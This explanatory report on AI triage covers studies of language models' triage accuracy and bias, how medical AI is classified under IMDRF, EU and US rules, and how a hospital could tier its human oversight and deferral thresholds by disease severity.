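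The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians. If the physicians' score of 90.5% comes from those same three votes, it could never fall below 67%, because at least two of the three always agree with the majority. A score of 90.5% would then mean that the physicians were split on more than a quarter of the decisions. On those decisions, a model's answer that was marked wrong may match the answer of one of the three physicians.

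Gourabathina and colleagues did not separate emergencies from mild complaints, and most of their scenarios came from dermatology. The results are therefore better evidence of unnecessary care than of missed emergencies.

### Conversations and real users

A vignette gives a model all the facts at once, but a triage nurse has to collect them one question at a time. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 complete emergency department records. The models' weighted kappa with the recorded triage level was between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then used language models to turn the records into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Every model did worse on the conversations, even after reading them to the end.

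The models relied heavily on the first four turns, in which the patient explains why they have come. When Srirag's team deleted those turns, agreement with the correct level changed at every later stage, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models could find warning signs when asked. On average, there were 3.8 warning signs that Claude and GPT both identified in conversations with the most urgent patients, and 1.8 with the least urgent. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

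The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3 on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which underestimates urgency for the sickest patients and overestimates it for the mildest cases. In another test, the models could choose when in a conversation to assign a level. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.295 on 50 conversations. Three expert clinicians, who tended to wait longer before deciding, had kappas of 0.89 to 0.94.

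The clinicians' near-perfect agreement is surprising because nurses in the studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association assigned the right level only 59% of the time. Kappa and simple accuracy are different measures, and the artificial conversations may also have contained clearer clues than real ones. But the clinicians and models read the same text, so the gap between them is still too large to dismiss.

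Real users add another source of error. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people each received one of ten medical scenarios. They had to work out what was wrong and what to do, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

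| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming a condition or choosing the level of care. The gap between the model alone and the person with the model was much larger for naming a condition. A chatbot can identify a condition from its symptoms and still be little help if the user leaves out a symptom or can't tell which of several suggestions matters. In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words. One received advice to rest in a dark room, and the other received advice to get emergency care.

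The size of the gap is probably out of date, because all three models are old and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. But a developer can't assume the gap has closed, and can only find out by testing the chatbot with people. For a chatbot aimed at the public, sensitivity measured on complete vignettes should be treated as provisional.

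### Hospital records

The Thessaloniki study tested models on real records, which are less neat than invented cases, and found modest agreement with the physicians' triage levels. Nedos and colleagues report that DeepSeek v3.1 did best, assigning the same level as the physician for 59.4% of patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.47. GPT-5 Instant had the lowest kappa, 0.18.

The models also had to choose a department for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at this, but its F1 score varied greatly by department. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the patients who belong in a department and sends few others there. Claude scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, where a body part or the patient's age points to the right department. It scored only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes mild cases, where the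 choice depends on how ill the patient is.

Nedos and colleagues suggest that missing vital signs made the models perform worse. But they also report that vital signs were missing mainly for patients who were clearly not very ill. That might explain the poor result for the fast track but not the one for the shock room.

A model can also err towards caution in one decision but not in another. On average, GPT-5 Instant assigned slightly more urgent triage levels than the physicians did, yet it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians admitted. A hospital should therefore test separately each decision it plans to delegate.

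A good overall score can hide the worst errors, as a study of back pain shows. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 160 patients at a Beijing hospital, 20 for each of eight causes of low back pain. The models had to decide whether the problem was musculoskeletal and, if not, name the right department. With a full questionnaire, ChatGPT 5.1 was right for 93.1% of patients and DeepSeek V3.2 for 90.6%.

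| Cause of back pain | ChatGPT 5.1, errors in 20 | DeepSeek V3.2, errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) | 8 | 9 |
| Cancer that has spread to the spine | 3 | 4 |
| Infection of the spine | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five causes | 0 | 0 |

All 11 of ChatGPT's errors were in patients with cancer, as were 13 of DeepSeek's 15. DeepSeek correctly triaged all 20 patients with cancer that had spread to the spine when given only their main complaint, but 16 when given the full questionnaire. Ma and colleagues think the extra details may have steered the models towards other cancers, particularly myeloma.

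Triage here meant choosing a department, so an error did not necessarily cause a delay. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon who saw a patient with myeloma might order the blood tests that reveal it. The models did not have those test results, and doctors also find myeloma hard to recognise without them. With 20 patients per disease, ChatGPT's true accuracy for myeloma could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

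Comparing AI with perfect triage can also be unfair, because doctors make mistakes too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those recorded by ward doctors at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on the correct diagnoses. Three AI models then scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, partly on how much harm a patient would suffer if doctors acted on it. The researchers counted a low score as a serious safety risk.

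| | Original scores | Scores adjusted to match the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI models | 10–18% | 0–2% |
| Ward doctors, mostly random cases | 20% | 1% |
| Ward doctors, cases where the models disagreed with them | 23% | 2% |

On the original scores, every model had a lower rate of serious risk than the ward doctors. But the AI judges scored about one point more harshly than the specialists. Adjusting for this and using a different cut-off reduced the rates almost to zero and nearly eliminated the difference between models and doctors. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often models or doctors endanger patients.

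The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors. In the text, the cut-off applies to the patient-safety score, but in the caption of the results table it applies to a combined score that also rewards a good list of alternative diagnoses. Ward notes often contained no such list, so if the caption is right, part of the doctors' apparent risk comes only from brief note-taking.

The specialists were not always right either. The most senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists when judged against the senior doctors' diagnoses. This suggests that some of the models' "unsafe" diagnoses were correct, but 20 hand-picked cases can't show that AI is better than specialists in general.

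### What counted as the correct answer

Each of these studies measured agreement with some person's judgement.

| Study | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Triage level set by five clinicians, mostly from guidelines |
| Cai and colleagues | Triage level set by two urologists, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Triage level set by one author from guidelines |
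| Gourabathina and colleagues | Majority view of three physicians |
| Srirag and colleagues | Triage level from the emergency record behind each conversation |
| Bean and colleagues | Doctors' agreed answer to each scenario |
| Nedos and colleagues | Decision of the physician on duty |
| Ma and colleagues | Diagnosis that two surgeons agreed on after further tests |
| Bassett and colleagues | Diagnosis that two specialists agreed on from the full record |

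The Thessaloniki researchers measured whether the model agreed with a doctor, and they did not follow patients after triage. If the doctor and the model both sent home a man with chest pain who died that night of a torn aorta, the model's answer would count as correct. The model would be marked as missing an admission if it would have sent home a woman whom the doctor admitted as a precaution, even if she turned out to be well. The researchers can't say how often either situation occurred.

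The back pain study has a better reference standard because the surgeons knew the results of later tests. Those results show whether a patient had cancer, but not whether a wrong referral would have delayed treatment or shortened the patient's life.

Patient outcomes can also be a misleading standard for judging a model's risk ratings. If doctors treat a patient promptly, the patient may never deteriorate, and a model that rated the patient low risk would look right even though the patient needed urgent care. The best tests would record both the treatment each patient received and the outcome.

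### Pooled evidence from patients who deteriorated

Some older studies do use patient outcomes. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of emergency department models, pooled four studies that checked whether adult patients later needed critical care or deteriorated. In each study, the AI model ranked patients by risk better than conventional triage did, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89 compared with 0.74 to 0.80.

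The four studies date from 2018 to 2021 and tested models that calculate a risk, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. The wider literature also has serious weaknesses. Ashour and colleagues assessed the methods of 14 prediction studies and judged only one to have a low risk of bias.

The review calculated its projection of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits from the sensitivity and specificity in a few studies, not from counts in hospitals that used the AI. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, the review generally assumed 5% to 10% of visits. At 5%, 500 of the 10,000 visits would involve critical illness, so the projection amounts to raising sensitivity by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points and lowering specificity by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

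Whether preventing misses justifies the added false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the least favourable combination, AI prevents 12 misses and adds 120 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than ten times as bad. In the most favourable, it prevents 38 misses and adds 45 false alarms, so a miss need only be about 1.2 times as bad. NICE's 3% threshold for cancer implies a ratio of 32 to 1, and many emergency physicians would probably set a higher ratio for critical illness. At those ratios AI looks worth using, although the calculation ignores the extra harm that false alarms do in a full department.

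### Sex, race and labels in high-risk cases

An average for the high tier can hide differences between patients with the same disease. Acute coronary syndrome is an obvious case to check, because women are somewhat more likely than men to have symptoms such as nausea or breathlessness, with or without chest pain. A model that relies on the patient's opening complaint, as the models in the study by Srirag and colleagues did, could therefore miss more heart attacks in women even if it ignored the patient's sex. This concern does not come from a measured result.

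Even large studies may not show whether a model's accuracy differs by sex. Nedos and colleagues gave the models each patient's age, symptoms and, where available, vital signs, but not sex as a separate item. They reported results by clinic and by admission, not by sex. Detecting a difference also requires many patients with the disease. If a model's sensitivity for acute coronary syndrome were 95% in men and 90% in women, a study would need about 430 patients of each sex with the syndrome to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

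An easier method is to change the patient's sex in the text and see whether the advice changes. Gourabathina and colleagues swapped or removed the patient's gender, after excluding cases with gender-specific terms. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 percentage points of accuracy under both changes. GPT-4o was more sensitive to changes in tone than in gender.

A model may have good reason to advise a man and a woman differently, because sex changes the probability of some diseases, including heart disease at a given age. For a high-tier disease, a better test than identical advice is whether the model catches the same share of cases in women as in men. Swapping the sex in a vignette can't test this if the vignette describes symptoms more typical of men.

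The way a patient talks can affect a model's accuracy as much as who the patient is. When Gourabathina's team made descriptions more emotional or colloquial, accuracy fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5-32B. Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the team separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5-32B across all the changes of gender and tone, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

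Stigmatising labels in medical records, such as "drug-seeking", could be more dangerous than an emotional tone, because they carry a clinician's authority and suggest that the symptoms aren't real. The tone experiment did not test such labels, and the closest evidence is the ketoacidosis case described earlier, in which a reassuring remark made Claude Opus 4.6 much less likely to recommend emergency care. A hospital could test the effect of a label by adding it to the records of patients with heart attacks or sepsis and counting how many the model then under-triages.

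Srirag and colleagues cite research in which language models over-triaged marginalised groups when the medical facts were the same. Nurses and doctors have tended to make the opposite error, and Nedos and colleagues note that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent triage levels than white patients. Ashour and colleagues project that AI could reduce missed critical illness in some minority groups and among people with limited English. That projection rests largely on one study that compared hospitals before and after they introduced an AI tool, so other changes over the same period could explain its results.

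These human biases also affect the tests. If nurses rate Black patients with chest pain as less urgent than they are, and a study uses the nurses' ratings as the correct answers, a model that corrects the bias will lose marks for over-triage, while one that copies it will score well. To check whether a model treats groups equally, a hospital therefore needs to compare the model's advice with what happened to the patients, at least for the most dangerous diseases.

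## How the law classifies medical AI by risk

Regulators classify a triage system mainly by what its maker says it is for. The class largely determines whether anyone outside the company checks the system before it goes on sale. Most schemes take some account of how dangerous the disease is, but each gives a product a single class, however many diseases it covers.

### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) introduced a matrix based on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for.

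A condition is "critical" if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is "serious" if a correct diagnosis is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures, or if timely treatment is important to prevent lasting harm, but a short delay would not normally be disastrous. A "non-serious" condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

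The output can "treat or diagnose", which leads to action immediately or soon. It can "drive" care by guiding the next test or treatment, and IMDRF puts triage in this group. Or it can "inform" care without triggering action in the near term, for example by listing treatment options. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
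|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

An app that suggests remedies to people with a cold is in category I. A tool that helps nurses pick out possible heart attacks is in category III, because the condition is critical and triage drives care. Software that marks possible lung nodules for a radiologist probably belongs in category III too. In its examples, IMDRF treats skin cancer as critical. It places software that supplies pictures to help a doctor diagnose the disease in category III, and software that makes the diagnosis itself in category IV.

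The nodule detector and the heart attack tool share a category because "critical" covers severe diseases as well as urgent ones. The matrix therefore has the same weakness as a single danger score.

The role of the output can matter more than the disease. In IMDRF's examples, software that uses breathing measurements and a symptom diary to anticipate asthma attacks is in category I. A chatbot that used the same information to tell someone in the middle of an attack whether to go to hospital would be in category III.

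For triage, the weakest part of the matrix is its assumption that when software drives care, someone else makes the decision. That is true when a nurse reads the output, but if a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, there may be no further test and no one else to make the decision. IMDRF partly allows for this by treating a serious condition as critical when the public uses the software without specialist support. This doesn't change the classification for a heart attack, which is already in the top row.

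The matrix is still current. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 document and has no new matrix. It lists questions for developers, such as whether users have time to review the output and whether the software could be a single point of failure. IMDRF now doubts that it is always possible or useful to set completely rigid risk categories for any one disease, function or group of users.

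One of its examples is software that searches health records for people who may have prediabetes. A clinician reviews everyone the software flags but never hears about the people it does not flag. Many triage tools work this way, so clinicians can correct false alarms but not missed cases.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

EU device classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The software is in class IIb instead if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. Software intended only for monitoring has its own rule. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers can generally certify their own products. Software in the higher classes needs approval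 from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

A literal reading of Rule 11 would put the heart attack tool in class III, because a patient it sends home could die. The consultancy Cite Medical objects in *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* that the rule accounts for the severity of a possible harm but not its likelihood, so even some non-critical software could end up in class III. Using a disease's tier as a patient's risk has a similar problem.

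EU guidance softens the rule by linking it to the IMDRF matrix, which, according to Emergo by UL (2024), another consultancy, Rule 11 was meant to mirror. The guidance suggests these classes:

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

On this reading, the heart attack tool and the nodule detector are in class IIb. The cold adviser is only one class lower, in IIa, if people use it to make treatment decisions. But a manufacturer can't rely completely on the table, because MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by a group representing the member states, is not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means.

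In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the rule to put more software in lower classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes the main benefit for manufacturers as avoiding assessment by a notified body. Mondaq's *From Complexity to Clarity* points out that it is unclear how much software would reach class I. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The member states' governments must also agree before it becomes law.

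### The AI Act and emergency triage

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including rules on data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. A medical AI system can become high-risk in two ways.

The first way for an AI tool to count as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act is to be a medical device that needs outside assessment. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), says this means roughly class IIa and above. A class IIa tool that advises on colds and a class IIb tool for heart attacks would therefore both be "high-risk", and the Act has no higher level for the more dangerous disease.

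The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, decide where to send ambulances or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples, including software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only books appointments or transcribes emergency calls.

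The Commission limits its triage examples to systems that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, presumably because systems that do are likely to be medical devices. This distinction is difficult to apply because it is hard to rank emergency patients by urgency without assessing them. The draft also does not define an "emergency healthcare patient triage system", so it is unclear whether the term covers a symptom checker for people at home. Such a product is more likely to be high-risk as a medical device.

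Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that when a triage tool fits both routes, both apply at the same time. But the developer should not need two separate approvals. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, a product covered by both routes follows the assessment procedure in device law.

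The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage system that is not a medical device | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, neither group has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Medical devices must still comply with device law, but a triage system that is not a device currently falls under neither set of rules. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hospital could be using a triage tool in 2029 that has never had to meet them.

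The relationship between the AI Act and medical device law is also unsettled. The Commission wanted to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the Act's duties would not apply directly. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, reports that the Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026. But they let the Commission remove individual AI Act duties where device law gives at least equal protection, and it must specify these by August 2027. The revision of device law could reopen the question of whether to move medical devices.

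### Device classes and imaging software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices are the least risky, and most need no FDA review before sale. Most class II devices need FDA clearance, usually by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Class III devices need the strictest review, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective.

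Software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue is in class II, whether it looks for lung nodules or for bleeding in the brain. The FDA can ask for different tests for two such products, but it does not use the class to do so.

### Time to check the advice

Some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not legally a device at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. The software must meet four criteria:

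1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The first criterion rules out the lung nodule detector. The fourth is the main obstacle for a heart attack tool that uses only a nurse's notes. The FDA believes clinicians making urgent decisions generally don't have time to review the software's reasoning, so the tool would probably count as a device even if it explained every recommendation.

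Before 2026, the FDA treated time-critical use mainly as a problem under the third criterion. The January 2026 guidance moved it to the fourth. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says that readers who took this as a relaxation misread it. The FDA's examples of software that is still a device include one that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the agency has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

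This makes urgency more important than severity. Suppose one tool reads a family doctor's notes and recommends a scan for possible lung cancer, and another reads a nurse's notes and recommends immediate tests for a heart attack. The cancer tool could qualify for the exemption if the doctor can see which symptoms led to the recommendation and has time to check them. The heart attack tool probably could not. Yet a missed lung cancer can also be fatal, and the extra time helps only if the doctor uses it to check the recommendation.

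The basis of a language model's advice is also harder to review than that of a written rule. A doctor can compare a rule with a guideline, but a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data, methods and validation behind their software. These descriptions help a doctor judge whether to trust the model in general, but not whether it overlooked a sign in a particular patient.

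### Where general chatbots fall

A chatbot that gives triage advice directly to patients does not qualify for the US exemption, which covers only software meant for healthcare professionals. It is still a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and a company selling a general assistant can argue that it has no such intent. According to Covington, the 2026 guidance does not address software for patients, so it offers these companies little help.

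OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally, but a product's functions and marketing can also bring it under FDA oversight, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains. A chatbot that invites people to upload their medical records and ask whether to go to hospital is harder to defend as a general assistant than one that also writes emails and recipes.

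The EU also relies on intended purpose. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), whether software counts as a device depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does, not on how it works. A general chatbot with no medical claims therefore usually falls outside device law, while the same model sold as a symptom checker is usually a device. The AI Act places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, but none of them sets a minimum sensitivity for detecting heart attacks.

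The result is hard to justify from a patient's point of view. Someone with chest pain can get the same advice from the same model through two apps, and only one of the apps may have needed an outside assessment.

### Should the most dangerous disease set the class?

A general triage tool has only one class, even though it might be used for a cold, a case of pneumonia and a heart attack. IMDRF uses the highest category that applies to any condition in the maker's description. The next table applies that rule to a triage tool, treating pneumonia as serious and a heart attack as critical.

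| Conditions in the maker's description | Category if clinicians use it | Category if the public uses it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | I | I |
| Cold and pneumonia | II | III |
| Cold, pneumonia and heart attack | III | III |

The best argument for this rule is that nobody knows in advance which patients have the dangerous disease. A risk class based on the average patient would mostly reflect colds, as overall accuracy does.

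The objection to requiring the same evidence for every disease is that it takes many more test cases. If a symptom checker covers 49 diseases and a regulator requires 300 error-free cases of each to support a miss rate below 1%, the developer needs 14,700 cases. If the regulator requires that evidence only for ten high-tier diseases, the developer needs 3,000. The stricter requirement could keep a useful tool off the market while adding little safety, since missing a cold does little harm.

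A high risk class also doesn't guarantee good evidence about the dangerous diseases, because a developer could submit a large study in which nearly all the patients had minor illnesses. Whether an outside body examines the product should therefore depend on the most dangerous disease it covers, and how much evidence that body requires for each disease should depend on the disease's tier.

Another option is to divide a product into modules. IMDRF gives each piece of software its own category even when it is part of a larger system, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Osborne Clarke, one module with a high-risk use can make the whole system high-risk. Modules work well when one program handles skin images and another handles heart tracings. They are less useful for a language model that must work out which disease a patient might have before it can choose the right module.

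### The incentive to narrow the purpose

The highest-category rule gives developers a reason to leave dangerous diseases out of the product description. In the table, removing heart attack moves a clinicians' tool from category III to II, and removing pneumonia as well moves it to category I. A tool for the public drops only if the developer removes both. The developer can also lower the heart attack tool from category III to II by stating that its output only informs nurses, even if the software and the way nurses use it stay the same.

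Narrowing the software's stated purpose can be an improvement, since a developer that has tested its software only on skin conditions should not sell it for chest pain. But patients with an excluded disease may still use the software. Someone having a heart attack may open an app for indigestion, and if the app does not check for heart attacks, it will give the wrong advice without indicating any uncertainty.

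Regulators have some defences. In the draft guidelines, the Commission looks at marketing and instructions as well as the formal statement of purpose. According to Osborne Clarke, foreseeable uses count as part of the intended purpose unless the maker explicitly excludes them. This rule discourages vague claims, but a company can respond by adding exclusions that few patients will read.

A regulator can better test an exclusion by checking what the product does when an excluded patient uses it. Before accepting a low risk class for an indigestion app, the regulator could test the app on a few hundred heart attack cases described as indigestion. If the app sends nearly all of those patients to emergency care, its claim to cover only indigestion is credible. If it recommends antacids, the regulator should classify it as a tool that triages chest pain.

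## Matching human oversight to the tier

A triage product has only one legal class, but a hospital that uses it can supervise some of its decisions more closely than others. The hospital can choose which conditions the AI handles, what it may do alone, and when it must hand a case to a clinician (deferral). The hospital can also choose who reviews deferred cases and how soon, how many other cases to audit, and what would make it suspend the AI's permission to act alone.

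This table shows one way to set those levers for a chatbot that triages 1,000 patients a day. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients | Under 1% chance of any high-tier disease and under 10% chance of any medium-tier disease | Under 1% chance of any high-tier disease, but at least 10% chance of a medium-tier disease | At least 1% chance of any high-tier disease, or any danger sign |
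| What the AI may do alone | Give self-care advice and close the case | Book an appointment within two days | Move the patient up the queue, never down |
| When it must defer | The patient asks for a person, gives conflicting answers or gets worse | The same, or the patient has a risk factor such as pregnancy | Always |
| Who reviews, and how soon | Nobody beforehand | A nurse, the same day | A doctor, within 10 minutes for a possible emergency or one working day for a possible cancer |
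| Audit | 2% of cases, plus hospital records for everyone | 10% of cases, plus hospital records for everyone | A second doctor reassesses 10% without seeing the first opinion |
| What suspends the AI | 20 or more missed serious cases in a month | Agreement with the nurses falls below 95% | Sensitivity falls below target on a fixed set of test cases |

The thresholds treat a missed high-tier disease as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and a missed medium-tier disease as nine times as bad. Danger signs override the probabilities because medium-tier diseases can also kill, as the asthma cases in the ChatGPT Health test illustrate. Review times depend on urgency, so a possible heart attack must be reviewed sooner than a possible lung cancer, even though both are in the same column.

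### Why the leading diagnosis is the wrong trigger

The table sorts patients by the combined probability of all the high-tier diseases, $H$, that they might have:

$$P_H = \sum_{i \in H} q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's probability of disease $i$. For Humpherys and Jones's patient with chest discomfort, $P_H$ is 30%, so a doctor would review the case within minutes. A rule based on the leading diagnosis, acid reflux, would instead let the chatbot close the case. The patient's outcome risk would be a more precise guide than $P_H$, but calculating it requires a reliable death rate for each disease.

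Another common trigger is the model's confidence in its leading diagnosis. Two invented patients show why this is a poor substitute.

| | Patient with indigestion | Patient with a runny nose |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | Acid reflux 96%, heart attack 4% | Cold 55%, hay fever 45% |
| Defer if confidence is below 70% | AI decides alone | Doctor reviews |
| Defer if $P_H$ is at least 1% | Doctor reviews | AI decides alone |

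The confidence rule uses the doctor's time to tell a cold from hay fever and leaves a possible heart attack to the chatbot.

A rule that defers only a model's least confident predictions for human review can also leave most cancers with the software. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) tested such a rule on 811 patients. When the simpler of two models deferred the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence, it still made 67 errors among the remaining 731. Those 731 included 219 of the 265 malignant cases. The model probably classified most of those cancers correctly, but the hospital would be relying on it to do so.

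$P_H$ is useful only if the model's probabilities are reliable, and a low average calibration error does not guarantee that they are. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The smallest, Laya-421M, had a calibration error of only 0.025 on a yes-or-no triage question, but it answered "false" for 85% of the vignettes and missed two-thirds of the patients who needed immediate resuscitation.

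The wording of the question also affects the answers. Five larger models often answered "true" for patients who were urgent but did not need resuscitation. When the prompt explicitly excluded such patients, all five stopped doing so, and one model's accuracy rose from 71% to 97%. A vendor could therefore change how many patients doctors review by editing one sentence of a prompt, so a hospital should retest the system after any such edit.

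### How much work deferral leaves

*GLiDE* (2026), which introduces another decision model, gives the usual formulas for a confidence threshold $\tau$. For each of $N$ cases, the model gives an answer $\hat{k}_j$ with confidence $\hat{p}_j$, and the correct answer is $y_j$. The share of cases the AI decides alone is

$$\text{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_j \geq \tau]$$

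and its error rate on those cases is

$$\text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_j \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_j \geq \tau]\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{k}_j \neq y_j]}{\sum_j \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_j \geq \tau]}$$

Raising $\tau$ usually lowers both. A hospital can change $\tau$ at any time. It has less control over a model that can answer "I don't know", because the model learns during training when to give that answer.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that a system called Decision2Care was wrong on 71 of 546 cases. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases (49.3%) and deferred the other 277. Four of the errors were among the kept cases and 67 were among the deferred ones, so the system's confidence was a good indicator of which cases it was more likely to get wrong.

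The next table applies those results to 1,000 cases a day, assuming that each review takes five minutes and the clinicians make no mistakes.

| Policy | AI decides alone | Clinicians review | Clinician hours a day | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Defer below 0.70 | 493 | 507 | 42 | 7 |
| Defer below 0.80 | 271 | 729 | 61 | 2 |
| Keep only the largest error-free set | 126 | 874 | 73 | 0 |
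| Clinicians review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 83 | 0 |

Even when the AI decides half the cases, human review of the rest would fill more than five eight-hour shifts a day. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about 18 hours of review and prevents five or six errors, which is more than three hours per error prevented. That time is worthwhile if the errors are missed heart attacks but not if they are colds mistaken for hay fever, which is a good reason to set the threshold separately for each tier.

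The error-free set had only 69 cases, so its true error rate could be as high as 5%. The researchers could also identify the set only after they knew which answers were wrong. One competing system, which ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B, had no error-free set at any threshold, because even its most confident answers included a mistake.

The daily total also doesn't show the busiest hours. If 50 deferred cases arrive in one hour, the hospital needs at least five clinicians to keep up. With fewer, a patient with a possible heart attack could wait behind dozens of people with colds unless the software orders the queue by urgency.

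Some deferrals are avoidable because the patient knows the missing fact. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) lets a model choose among three answers: the patient needs emergency care now, the patient does not, or it depends on something missing from the conversation. When the model chooses the third, the system should ask for the missing information before deciding. For example, when someone with diabetes is vomiting, a chatbot could ask for a ketone reading and call a clinician if the person can't take one.

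### Utah's staged pilots

Utah temporarily waives some state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. It controls risk mainly by limiting which uses they can test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The pilots have so far excluded emergency care, unstable patients and controlled drugs.

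In autumn 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and it does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

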